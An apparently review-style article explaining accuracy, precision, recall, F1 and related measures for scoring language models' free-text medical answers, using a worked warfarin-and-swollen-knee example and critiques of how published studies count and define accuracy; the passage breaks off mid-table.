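# Accuracy and precision as measures of correctness in language models' free-text medical answers

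## What accuracy and precision measure, and why medicine relies on them

Accuracy and precision measure how often a source of answers is right. Accuracy is the share of all judged items that are correct, while precision is the share of the source's assertions that are correct. Physicians have long used both to describe blood tests, scans and screening programmes, though they usually call precision the positive predictive value. Computer scientists use them for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, medical researchers have applied the same measures to large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language.

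A diagnostic test returns one label for each patient, such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes", but a language model may answer a clinical question with several paragraphs of free text. This answer can be partly right, and it can be right for one patient and wrong for another. Anyone measuring its accuracy must choose what to count as an item and a reference standard to compare the answer with, such as an exam key, a guideline, a patient record or the judgement of an expert panel. The calculation is then the same as for a diagnostic test.

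### The two-by-two table

All the basic measures come from one table. Suppose a clinic tests a group of people for a disease, and a more reliable method has already established who has it. Each person then falls into one of the table's four cells.

| | Has the disease | Does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Test negative | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

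A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Each measure divides some of these cells by others.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all people with a correct result |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of positive results that are correct |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of people with the disease who test positive |
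| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of people without the disease who test negative |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Two of the measures have two names each because medicine and machine learning developed them separately. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports sensitivity, specificity and accuracy as the usual measures in medicine, and recall, precision and F1 as the newer ones from machine learning. Recall and sensitivity have the same formula, so reporting both repeats the same number.

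The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A test with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 score of 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%. The F1 score can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which, like the formulas for precision and recall, does not include true negatives. All three measures are therefore easier to apply to free text than accuracy or specificity, since nobody can count the wrong statements that a model did not write.

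### How prevalence changes the numbers

Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and the clinic uses it to screen 1,000 people. Perhaps 5% of them have the disease (this share is called the prevalence). Of these 50 people, 45 test positive and 5 test negative. Of the 950 people without the disease, 855 test negative and 95 test positive. The test is right for 45 + 855 = 900 people, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 45 of the 140 people who test positive have the disease, so its precision is 32%, and about two-thirds of the positive results are wrong.

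In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same test gives 450 true positives, 50 false negatives, 450 true negatives and 50 false positives. Accuracy is still 90%, but precision rises to 90%, even though the test has not changed.

| | Test, 5% prevalence | Test, 50% prevalence | Always "no", 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 450 | 0 |
| False positives | 95 | 50 | 0 |
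| False negatives | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| True negatives | 855 | 450 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 32% | 90% | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| F1 score | 47% | 90% | 0% |

Writing the formulas with the prevalence *p* in them shows why:

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

precision = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

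Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of people who are sick and well. Sensitivity and specificity are equal for this test, so its accuracy is the same at any prevalence. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. It falls as a disease becomes rarer, because there are fewer sick people to test positive and more healthy people who can falsely test positive. For this test, precision falls to 50% at a prevalence of 10%, and to about 8% at 1%.

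The last column of the table shows a "test" that returns "no" for everybody. At 5% prevalence it is right for the 950 healthy people, so its accuracy is 95%, higher than the real test's, but it misses every case. Its accuracy is always 1 − *p*, so it is more accurate than the real test whenever prevalence is below 10%. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give the same warning about models that search clinical notes for a condition documented in only 5% of them. They recommend the F1 score and balanced accuracy, which is the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is 90% for the real test at any prevalence and 50% for the one that always returns "no".

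*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) gives the counts for four language models that screened some 4,500 articles for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one question. Only 172 of the articles were relevant. Gemma 7B rejected every article, so it found none of the relevant ones, yet it had the highest accuracy of the four, 96.17%. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 relevant articles, more than any other model, but had the lowest accuracy, 91.8%, because it also let through 281 irrelevant ones. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore put Gemma, which was useless for this task, above Llama, which was the most useful.

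The F1 score rules out the useless models but does not settle which of the rest is best. Llama 3.1 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 both score 0.31. The fine-tuned model missed 125 relevant articles and wrongly kept 82, while Llama 3.1 missed 90 and wrongly kept 281. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a relevant article than to read an irrelevant one. *LLM4SCREENLIT* also reports a weighted error measure that counts a missed article ten times as heavily as one wrongly kept, and Llama 3.1 does better on it. Neither accuracy nor F1 includes such a weight, so someone has to choose one.

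Readers can quickly check a published accuracy for a yes-or-no task by comparing it with the score from giving the same answer to every case. If the paper does not give the share of positive cases, its accuracy is nearly impossible to interpret.

### Precision as repeatability

In the science of measurement, precision instead means how close repeated measurements are to each other, while accuracy means how close they are to the true value. A blood pressure cuff that reads 150, 151 and 150 when the true pressure is 130 is precise in this sense but inaccurate. Clinicians learn this meaning from laboratory work, and some medical papers on language models use it when they call a model's answers "precise", meaning that the model gave much the same answer when asked the question again.

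Looser uses of these terms are also common. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses "moderate precision" to mean that a confidence interval is fairly narrow. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) defines an accurate response as one that is "factually correct, precise, and free of errors", where "precise" seems to mean exact or specific.

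A paper's method section usually shows which meaning of precision it uses. A count of false positives, or a fraction with everything the model asserted in the denominator, suggests positive predictive value, while a standard deviation or repeated runs suggest repeatability. Many authors avoid the confusion by calling repeatability "consistency". *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a review that uses this term, found that graders checked consistency in only 8 of 71 studies. From here on, precision means the share of assertions that are correct.

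### How many studies report accuracy

Several teams have counted which measures medical studies of language models use, and their percentages for accuracy range from about 19% to 95%, mostly because they counted in different ways.

*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and *JAMA* later published it as *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*. It sorted 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 and found that 95.4% assessed accuracy, which is the highest such figure and the one other papers quote most readily. Only 5% of the studies used real patient data. The others relied on material such as exam questions, invented cases and questions written by experts.

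The 95.4% is the share of studies that assessed accuracy, which Bedi and colleagues define broadly as any measure of how close the output is to the true or expected answer. Their examples include human-judged correctness and ROUGE, a score for how much of a reference text's wording recurs in the answer. A study can therefore count as assessing accuracy without computing the fraction in the formula above. Each study could also have several labels, so *Large language models in healthcare quality management* is wrong to report that 95.4% of the studies "focused exclusively on accuracy metrics". Of the 519 studies, 15.8% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 11% of the studies must have assessed accuracy and at least one of these.

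*A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine* (Shool, Adimi and colleagues, 2025) also ranks accuracy first, but at 21.78%. The review covered 761 studies, up to January 2025, and recorded every evaluation parameter under the name used in its study. This produced 2,239 entries, about three per study, of which 419 were "accuracy". The percentage is a share of entries, so accuracy would have reached only 34% even if all 761 studies had measured it once.

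The headline figure of 21.78% also doesn't match the counts. It is the review's value for English-only studies, whereas dividing 419 by 2,239 gives 18.7%. Because the team kept each study's own words, "correctness" (34 entries), "sensitivity" (31) and "specificity" (30) are counted separately from "accuracy". Bedi and colleagues would probably have put all of them under one heading. If each of the 419 accuracy entries came from a different study, then 55% of the studies reported something called accuracy.

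Matsuoka and colleagues provide a check on that estimate, since they started from the same 25,156 search records and 761 articles. They kept the 247 studies with numbers they could score, and counted by study. Accuracy appears in 143 of them, or 57.9%. They treated the F1 score and the area under the curve (the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher risk score than a random healthy one) as equivalent to accuracy. But they put words such as "reliability" and "completeness" in other categories, and 36 of the 247 studies gave no usable number. Both probably pull the figure below that of Bedi and colleagues.

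Accuracy is more common as a measure in studies where people grade the answers. In the review by Yang and colleagues, which ran to July 2025, 56 of the 71 such studies (about 79%) used accuracy but defined it in different ways. It covered factual correctness in 45 studies, agreement with guidelines in 12, the quality of the cited evidence in 10 and whether the information was up to date in 4, with some studies combining several of these.

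| Review | What counted as accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Any comparison with the true or expected answer | 95.4% of 519 studies |
| Shool and colleagues | The word "accuracy" in the study's own terms | 419 of 2,239 entries (18.7%) |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | Accuracy, F1 or area under the curve, with a usable number | 143 of 247 studies (57.9%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Graders' ratings of correctness, guideline agreement, sources or currency | 56 of 71 studies (79%) |

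These figures cannot show whether accuracy is becoming less common as a measure, because each team counted differently. The two reviews published in August 2026 also cover older work, one up to January 2025 and the other up to July 2025.

Studies report precision much less often than accuracy. Shool and colleagues' list of the 16 most common parameters includes sensitivity and specificity but not precision. *Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* is one of the few reviews to count precision separately: 17 studies used accuracy (63%), 10 used precision and recall (37%) and 9 used F1 (33%). Most of the studies that used precision and recall had models pick out medical terms from text or work on herbal formulas. These tasks produce lists, and each entry is clearly right or wrong.

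### Why these measures dominate

Medicine's reliance on these measures comes from diagnostic testing. It has an established way of judging anything that sorts patients, and many uses of language models are sorting tasks. Huang, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, reviewed 40 studies in which models worked on real clinical records of children. In 33 of them, the researchers compared the output with labels that people had assigned. Accuracy was the most common measure (20 studies), followed by F1 (12), sensitivity (9) and specificity (8). In literature screening, *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds precision, recall, specificity and F1 in nearly every paper of the group it surveys. The two-by-two table is the right tool for such work. A hospital that wants a model to flag abnormal scan reports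 needs to know how many it will miss and how many false alarms the staff will have to read, which recall and precision measure.

Licensing exams are the other main source. They come with an answer key, so there is little dispute about whether a reply is correct, at least when the model picks from listed options. In the review by Bedi and colleagues, 44.5% of studies tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing questions. This is a reasonable approach, because society already uses exams to help decide who may practise medicine, and a model that sits the same paper gets a mark on the same scale as a medical student. Bedi and colleagues object that an exam that helps to certify a person does not necessarily certify a program, and later results support them. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) report that models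 now routinely beat people on licensing exams, but that how this carries over to clinical practice remains poorly understood. Exam scores are still useful for ruling models out, since there is little case for letting a model that fails give medical advice.

Cost also matters a great deal, because once an answer key exists, a program can mark thousands of answers for almost nothing and do it again when the next model comes out. Clinicians are slow and expensive graders. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* covers 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023, and among those in which medical professionals judged the answers, 64% used 50 or fewer questions. With 50 questions, one changed verdict moves accuracy by two percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point with 1,000 exam questions. Automated marking can therefore provide a level of statistical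 certainty that expert panels rarely can.

A single percentage also makes models easy to compare. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* could pool results from many studies because it needed only two numbers from each, the number of correct answers and the total number of questions. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a network meta-analysis, which links studies through the models they have in common and so can compare two models that nobody has tested against each other. Neither analysis would be possible if every study had devised its own scale.

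This benefit holds only if the percentages measure the same thing. When Matsuoka and colleagues converted accuracy results to a common scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.72 for studies that reported percentages and 0.85 for those that used rating scales, such as marks from 1 to 5. The studies differed in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the scale. But a mean rating of 4.4 out of 5 is a different quantity from 85% of answers correct, and calling both "accuracy" encourages readers to compare them.

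Finally, clinicians, reviewers and editors already know these measures. A reader can recompute them from four counts, as the screening example shows, and a statistician can calculate in advance how many cases a study needs. McKinney and colleagues note that many journals now require a reporting checklist, and the one for language models, TRIPOD-LLM, stresses performance measures suited to the task. For most tasks, authors already have suitable measures.

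The alternatives are much less standardized. Yang and colleagues found studies that rated "usefulness" and had to classify them under relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on what each study meant by the word. *Testing and evaluation of generative large language models*, a review of language models applied to patient records, lists 57 different measures. The 16 most common parameters that Shool and colleagues found account for only 997 of their 2,239 entries, so more than half of the entries are scattered over labels that few other studies use. A researcher who replaces accuracy with a better measure of the same answers will often have nothing to compare the result with.

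## Deciding what to count in a free-text answer and what to compare it with

Changing either the unit (the item that gets a verdict, such as the whole answer or each statement in it) or the reference standard can turn a good score into a poor one for the same free-text answer. An invented example shows this and is reused for every scoring method from here on.

### The example: a swollen knee on warfarin

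A 68-year-old takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. One knee has been painful and swollen for two days, and the patient asks a language model whether to take ibuprofen. The model answers:

> Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, so you should avoid it. Paracetamol is usually a better choice, and it does not affect warfarin. Resting the knee will ease the pain, and a cold pack will ease the swelling. Gout is a common cause of a swollen knee, and osteoarthritis can also cause swelling.

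The answer makes eight claims, and seven of them are correct.

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Correct |
| 2 | The patient should avoid ibuprofen | Correct |
| 3 | Paracetamol is usually a better choice | Correct |
| 4 | Paracetamol does not affect warfarin | False |
| 5 | Rest eases the pain | Correct |
| 6 | A cold pack eases the swelling | Correct |
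| 7 | Gout is a common cause | Correct |
| 8 | Osteoarthritis can also cause swelling | Correct |

Patient advice from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) supports the verdicts. According to *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, patients on warfarin should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because it makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting. Another NHS page, *Knee pain*, covers rest, ice packs, gout and osteoarthritis.

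Claim 4 is false as it stands because the model did not limit it to brief use. With that limit it would be nearly true, since bpacnz, a New Zealand organisation that advises doctors on prescribing, considers occasional doses over two or three days unlikely to have a significant effect.

A good answer also had to make four points, and this one makes only two of them.

| Needed point | Harm if missing | In the answer? |
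|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen | Severe | Yes |
| Get the knee assessed the same day for bleeding or infection in the joint | Severe | No |
| Have an INR check if taking paracetamol regularly | Moderate | No |
| Use a safer painkiller | Mild | Yes |

The INR (international normalised ratio) is a blood test that shows how slowly the blood clots. Queensland Health's *Appendix 2*, an Australian table of warfarin interactions, supports two of the severity grades. It rates the interaction with paracetamol "moderate" and the interaction with ibuprofen's group of painkillers "major", meaning that it may be life-threatening or need medical treatment.

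The same-day assessment matters because people on drugs like warfarin are more likely to bleed into a joint, and because the swelling could be caused by infection. *Septic arthritis score (SAS)* notes that infection is widely considered the most serious possible cause of a suddenly painful, swollen knee. Untreated, it can destroy the joint and lead to sepsis and death. *Aetiology and Management of Acute Septic Arthritis and Prosthetic Joint Infection Presentations* lists gout and joint bleeding among the conditions that doctors must distinguish from infection. An answer that mentions gout but not infection could therefore falsely reassure the patient.

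### Which unit to count

The table applies five possible units to the same answer. Recommended action appears twice, because the patient faces two separate decisions.

| Unit | What the grader asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Is the answer acceptable? | Depends on the grader's rule |
| Final diagnosis | Does it name the right cause? | No score, since it settles on no cause |
| Set of options | How many of four possible causes (bleeding, infection, gout, osteoarthritis) does it name? | 2 of 4 |
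| Recommended action | Does it advise against ibuprofen? | Right |
| Recommended action | Does it send the patient for same-day assessment? | Wrong |
| Single claim | How many of its claims are correct? | 7 of 8 |

A single verdict on the whole answer is quick to give and suits short replies to narrow questions. With longer replies, the verdict depends largely on how the grader reads the question. One grader could pass this answer because the patient asked about ibuprofen and got the right advice, while another could fail it for leaving a patient with a possible joint infection at home. The verdict alone does not show how the grader read the question.

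The final diagnosis suits case puzzles with one solution, but it covers only one step of a doctor's work. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, took 36 patient cases from a medical manual and tested three models on five steps, from listing possible diagnoses to recommending treatment. All three were nearly perfect at the final diagnosis, but ChatGPT-4o scored only 30.8% at choosing which tests to order. Scoring only the diagnosis would have missed the models' main weakness. The models were also given the correct answers to all the earlier steps before they made the final diagnosis, which greatly narrowed the choice.

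A set of options suits questions with several right answers, such as which diagnoses to consider, and allows partial credit. But it usually counts every item equally, so leaving out joint infection lowers the example answer's score no more than leaving out osteoarthritis would.

Of the parts of an answer that can be scored, the recommended action is closest to what happens to the patient. *Enhancing Triage Efficiency and Accuracy in Emergency Rooms* (2023) compared ChatGPT's advice to admit or discharge 56 prostate cancer patients with what emergency doctors had done. ChatGPT recommended admission for 22 of the 23 patients the doctors admitted (sensitivity 95.7%), but recommended discharge for only 6 of the 33 they sent home (specificity 18.2%). It agreed with the doctors in 28 of 56 cases (50%). Scoring only the action gives a model full credit for recommending admission because of the wrong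 disease.

Scoring each claim separately gives the most detail and shows a clinician exactly which sentence is wrong. It suits long answers, though someone must first split the text into claims. Its main weakness is that it covers only what the answer contains. The example scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, and would score the same if the patient did not need a doctor. It includes only 2 of the 4 points the patient needed, so a study that reports just one of these numbers gives a very incomplete picture.

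### Which reference standard to use

McKinney and colleagues point out that the research question determines the reference standard, and that free text may have no single correct output. Four kinds of reference are common.

**Exam keys** suit tests of knowledge, but a key covers only what the examiner asked. If the question were "Which painkiller should this patient avoid?", the example answer would get full marks. Keys can also leak into a model's training data. To guard against this, Hadi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians*, tested GPT-3.5 only on cases published after its training. Gaebe and van der Woerd (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic tool for medical learners*, gave the same cases to newer models and acknowledge that the later training data may have given these an advantage.

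**Guidelines** and other official advice suit questions about what to do, but they are written for a typical patient. The NHS advice on knee pain includes taking ibuprofen, which is reasonable for most people but dangerous for this patient. A grader who used that page alone would mark the model's best sentence wrong. The NHS's *Joint pain* page avoids the problem by advising people to ask a pharmacist or GP which painkiller to take.

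Official advice also varies by country. The NHS warns about taking more than 2 g of paracetamol a day with warfarin for more than a few days, while the Government of British Columbia's *Appendix A* sets the threshold at 1.3 g a day. If a model told the patient that taking three 500 mg tablets a day (1.5 g) for a week would not affect warfarin, the claim would be consistent with the NHS threshold but wrong by British Columbia's.

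Sources also differ on the timing of the blood test. Queensland Health requires an INR check 48 to 72 hours after a patient starts or stops any medicine. The British product information, emc's *Warfarin 5 mg tablets*, calls for more frequent INR checks after any change in medicines, including those bought without a prescription, but gives no time frame.

Advice also goes out of date. The NHS last reviewed its warfarin page in April 2022 and set the next review for April 2025. A page past its review date may still be correct, but a model that follows newer advice can lose marks when graded against it. Graders should therefore choose the source, its date and the country before scoring, and report all three. Readers cannot repeat the scoring if they are told only that the answers were compared with "current guidelines".

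**Patient records** are a suitable reference for tasks such as extracting diagnoses from notes, and for cases in which the outcome is known. They show what doctors did, which may not be what they should have done. In the emergency study, doctors' decisions were the reference for admission, yet in the same paper ChatGPT's diagnoses were judged more accurate than the doctors' in most cases. So when ChatGPT's decision to admit a patient was counted as false, the doctor could have been wrong not to admit them.

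Records can also contain information that nobody had at the time, which McKinney and colleagues call temporal leakage. If a hospital later found blood in the patient's knee, it would be unfair to fail the answer for not diagnosing this, but fair to fail it for not including a referral to someone who could.

**Expert panels** can judge answers that no key or guideline covers, so they are the natural choice for open questions. The example needs a panel because it takes clinical judgement to conclude that someone on warfarin should be seen the same day. NHS advice is to call the 111 helpline at once about a badly swollen knee, and to seek urgent help for a painful joint if the skin around it is swollen and hot, but the patient mentioned neither heat nor how bad the swelling was.

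Hu, Lin and Lin (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education*, and at least 19 of them relied on experts. In one of the others, only patients rated the answers, and they rated ChatGPT-4o's as more accurate than those of human health professionals. Patients' ratings measure how accurate an answer seems to people who may not be able to check it.

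A study must decide what to do when experts disagree. *Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing* (2024) tested software that assigns diagnosis codes to phrases from brain scan reports. The study counted a code as correct only when all four reviewers had chosen it. This gives a dependable reference for easy phrases but none for ambiguous ones, where the software is presumably more likely to make mistakes.

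### The missing true negatives

Accuracy and specificity need a count of true negatives, which in a free-text answer would be the wrong statements that the model rightly did not make. There is no limit to the number of such statements, so they cannot be counted. For instance, the example answer did not tell the patient to double the warfarin dose, take aspirin instead or ignore the pain for a month.

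Any number of true negatives is therefore arbitrary, and the choice can change the score a great deal. If the seven correct claims are true positives, the false claim is a false positive and the two missing points are false negatives, accuracy with no true negatives is 7 / 10 = 70%. If someone lists ten wrong statements that the model avoided, accuracy for the same answer rises to 17 / 20 = 85%, and with ninety it reaches 97 / 100 = 97%. Specificity rises from 0% to 91% and then 99%.

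Studies avoid this problem by limiting the answers the model can choose from. Hadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 150 cases from Medscape, a website for health professionals, each with four possible answers. ChatGPT picked one and explained why it accepted or rejected each option. Raters labelled each of the 600 explanations a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, so a wrong option that ChatGPT rightly rejected counted as a true negative. Gaebe and van der Woerd did the same with three other models.

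The next table gives the published counts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the newer models, alongside counts for an imaginary model that always picks a wrong option.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered correctly | 119 of 150 (79%) | 74 of 150 (49%) | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| True positives | 119 | 73 | 0 |
| False positives | 31 | 77 | 150 |
| False negatives | 31 | 77 | 150 |
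| True negatives | 419 | 373 | 300 |
| Accuracy, by option | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| Precision | 79% | 49% | 0% |
| Recall | 79% | 49% | 0% |
| Specificity | 93% | 83% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 got about half the cases right, yet its accuracy is 74%, because the item is now an option instead of a case. A wrong choice produces two errors: the model accepts a wrong option and rejects the right one. It still gets credit for rejecting the other two. If *c* is the share of cases answered correctly and *k* is the number of options, then

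accuracy by option = 1 − 2(1 − *c*) / *k*

With four options, a model that is always wrong scores 50% and one that guesses at random scores 62.5%. With ten options, the model that is always wrong would score 80%. Adding obviously wrong options to a test would therefore raise models' accuracy.

Precision and recall are not inflated in this way, but they add no information either. When a model picks one option and only one is right, every false positive comes with a false negative, so both measures equal the share of cases answered correctly. All four measures in the table therefore follow from that share.

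Readers can also use this to check published counts. True positives and false negatives must add up to the number of correct options, here 150. For the two smaller models that Gaebe and van der Woerd tested, they add up to 157 and 153, so some of the counts must be wrong.

Mixing the two kinds of item can mislead researchers even about their own results. Gaebe and van der Woerd's abstract gives correct response rates of 79%, 65% and 62% for their three models, "outperforming GPT-3.5 (74%)", though two of these rates are below 74%. The matching rate for GPT-3.5 is 49%, and the 74% is either its accuracy by option or its count of correct cases with a percent sign added.

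Counting only the four options also leaves most of the free text unscored. Hadi and colleagues found that ChatGPT struggled to interpret laboratory values and scans, but they found this by reading the answers separately, and the two-by-two table does not include it.

The brain scan study had no fixed list of options, so it needed another way to identify true negatives. Its software scored how well each possible code matched a phrase. The researchers set a threshold at the average score of the correct matches, and counted a phrase as a true negative if its best matches all scored below that threshold. A different threshold would have given a different specificity.

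A sounder solution is to score a yes-or-no decision about each patient. The emergency study could count true negatives because every patient was either admitted or discharged. A study could do the same for the knee question by collecting 100 patients with knee pain, some of whom need same-day care, and recording whether the model advises it. A true negative would then be a patient who doesn't need same-day care and isn't advised to seek it. Where no such decision exists, precision and recall are better.

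### When "accuracy" is really recall

Even after settling the unit and the reference, authors may use "accuracy" for a different calculation. Chai and Zomorrodi's main measure is the overlap between the options a model chose and the correct ones. If the key lists five possible diagnoses and the model finds three, its accuracy is 60%. They state openly that this is recall. With *G* as the set of correct options, *P* as the set that the model chose, *P* ∩ *G* as the options in both and bars for the number of options in a set, their formulas are:

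recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|

F1 = 2 |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

For the final diagnosis, both sets contain one option, so all three formulas give the same result, 0 or 1. For the other steps, the results can differ widely. Suppose a question has ten options, five of them correct. One model chooses three correct options and nothing else, while another chooses all ten.

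| | Three correct options only | All ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (Chai and Zomorrodi's "accuracy") | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| F1 | 75% | 67% |
| Accuracy by option (Gaebe and van der Woerd's "accuracy") | 80% | 50% |

Both rows labelled "accuracy" follow published definitions, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. If recall is the only measure, a model can score well by selecting every option, which for medical tests would mean needless cost, and sometimes harm, for the patient.

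In Chai and Zomorrodi's study, more elaborate prompts raised ChatGPT-4o's score for choosing tests from 30.8% to 50.7% and lowered its score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. The model may have become better at the first task and worse at the second, or it may have just chosen more tests and fewer diagnoses. We can tell these explanations apart only by looking at precision, which Chai and Zomorrodi report in a supplementary file. They also note that their measure ignores how serious an omission is and whether an extra choice could harm the patient.

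A measure that McKinney and colleagues describe, the Tversky index, gives the two kinds of error different weights:

Tversky index = |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P* ∩ *G*| + *α* × wrong options chosen + *β* × correct options missed)

Setting both weights to ½ gives F1. If missing a diagnosis is four times as bad as adding a wrong one (*α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8), the cautious model in the table scores 65% and the one that ticks everything scores 83%, the reverse of their order under F1. The weights are a clinical judgement and should be set before anyone sees the scores.

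Some studies use "accuracy" for something other than a share of correct items. In the diabetes studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, it was a rating scale in six, a right-or-wrong mark in five and a mean absolute error in two. The last two measured the error in a model's estimate of the carbohydrate in a meal, so a lower "accuracy" was better. The quickest way to interpret a published accuracy is to find its denominator, which may be all cases, all options, all correct options or everything the model chose. If the paper does not give one, the percentage cannot be compared with any other.

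## Marking a whole answer right or wrong

The simplest way to score a free-text answer is to mark the whole answer as a single item, either correct or incorrect. Graders decide this in several ways, which can give very different percentages correct for the same answers.

### How graders reach the verdict

The most mechanical method works only for questions with lettered options. A program looks for the chosen letter in the model's reply and compares it with the exam key. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, scored 14 models this way on 3,076 questions from four public sets. Three contain exam-style questions with four options: MedQA-USMLE from the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams, and MedBullets from a question bank for exam preparation. The fourth, PubMedQA, asks for a yes, no or maybe on whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. The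 best models got 94.7% of the US licensing questions right, compared with 87% for human experts.

If the grading program looks for a letter and finds none, it marks the reply wrong, even if the reply names the correct answer. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained a small model to answer medical questions with ranked lists. It kept producing lists even when the prompt asked for a letter, so it scored only 10.68% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 48.91% when the task was to write a list. The lower score mostly reflects formatting. Researchers can spot this problem by reading some of the replies marked wrong. A score below chance, which is 25% with four options, is another warning sign.

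When a question has no answer options, a program can extract the model's final answer, often from a last line that the model was prompted to write, and check whether its wording matches the reference. This test rejects correct synonyms, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". Taveekitworachai's team scored the same short answers by exact match and with a language model as grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 10.89% by exact match and 49.20% with the grader, and GPT-4.1 Mini's was 9.30% and 47.02%. Exact matching is reliable only when a correct answer can take just one form, such as a number in a stated unit.

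A grader can instead decide whether the answer means the same as the reference. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the language model Claude Sonnet 5 for this, giving it the question, the text of the correct option and the answer being graded. The correct options averaged 3.4 words, so the grader usually had little to compare. It reasonably accepted "CRISPR-Cas9" where the key was "CRISPR". It also accepted DNA damage in general where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA, a verdict rated borderline by an expert who reviewed 50 of them. Graders therefore need a rule on how specific an answer must be. Otherwise, if the key is "gonococcal arthritis", one grader might accept "joint infection" and another might reject it.

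*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule for diagnoses that models gave without seeing any options. When a program could not score a diagnosis automatically, the language model GPT-5-mini received the original options without the key and picked the one that the diagnosis described. The diagnosis was correct if that option was the right one. This rule may be more lenient with vague answers, since "joint infection" would match the right option if that were the only infection listed. Two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the grader had accepted.

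Finally, graders can rate each answer on a scale, such as from poor to excellent, and researchers can count all answers above a cutoff as accurate. This suits longer answers, which are often only partly right, but someone has to decide where to set the cutoff.

### The case for a single mark

A single mark is easy to understand and to check. Two researchers who score the same answers with the same key and letter-matching program will get the same result. If the grader looks only at the final answer, a longer or more confident explanation does not raise the score.

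Grading with a language model is also cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for more than 60,000 verdicts, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

For questions that have one answer, such as which organism causes a disease, a more elaborate score adds work without adding much information.

However, these marks are reliable only if the answer key is. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison were marked wrong on the same 107 multiple-choice questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited 612 of the keys, including those for all 107 questions, and rated 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. Leaving out the 125 questions whose keys it flagged across the audit raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their order. Faulty keys therefore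 matter more for measuring how good a model is than for choosing between models.

### Where the line falls on a rating scale

*Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a cut-off can matter. The researchers wrote 26 open questions based on a German guideline on when to replace an arthritic hip, and asked five systems to answer them between November 2024 and February 2025. Three orthopaedic surgeons agreed on a rating for each answer without knowing which system had written it. The table gives the ratings for the lowest-rated system, Consensus Premium, which bases its answers on research papers, and for the highest-rated, GPT-4o.

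| Rating | Meaning | Consensus Premium | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
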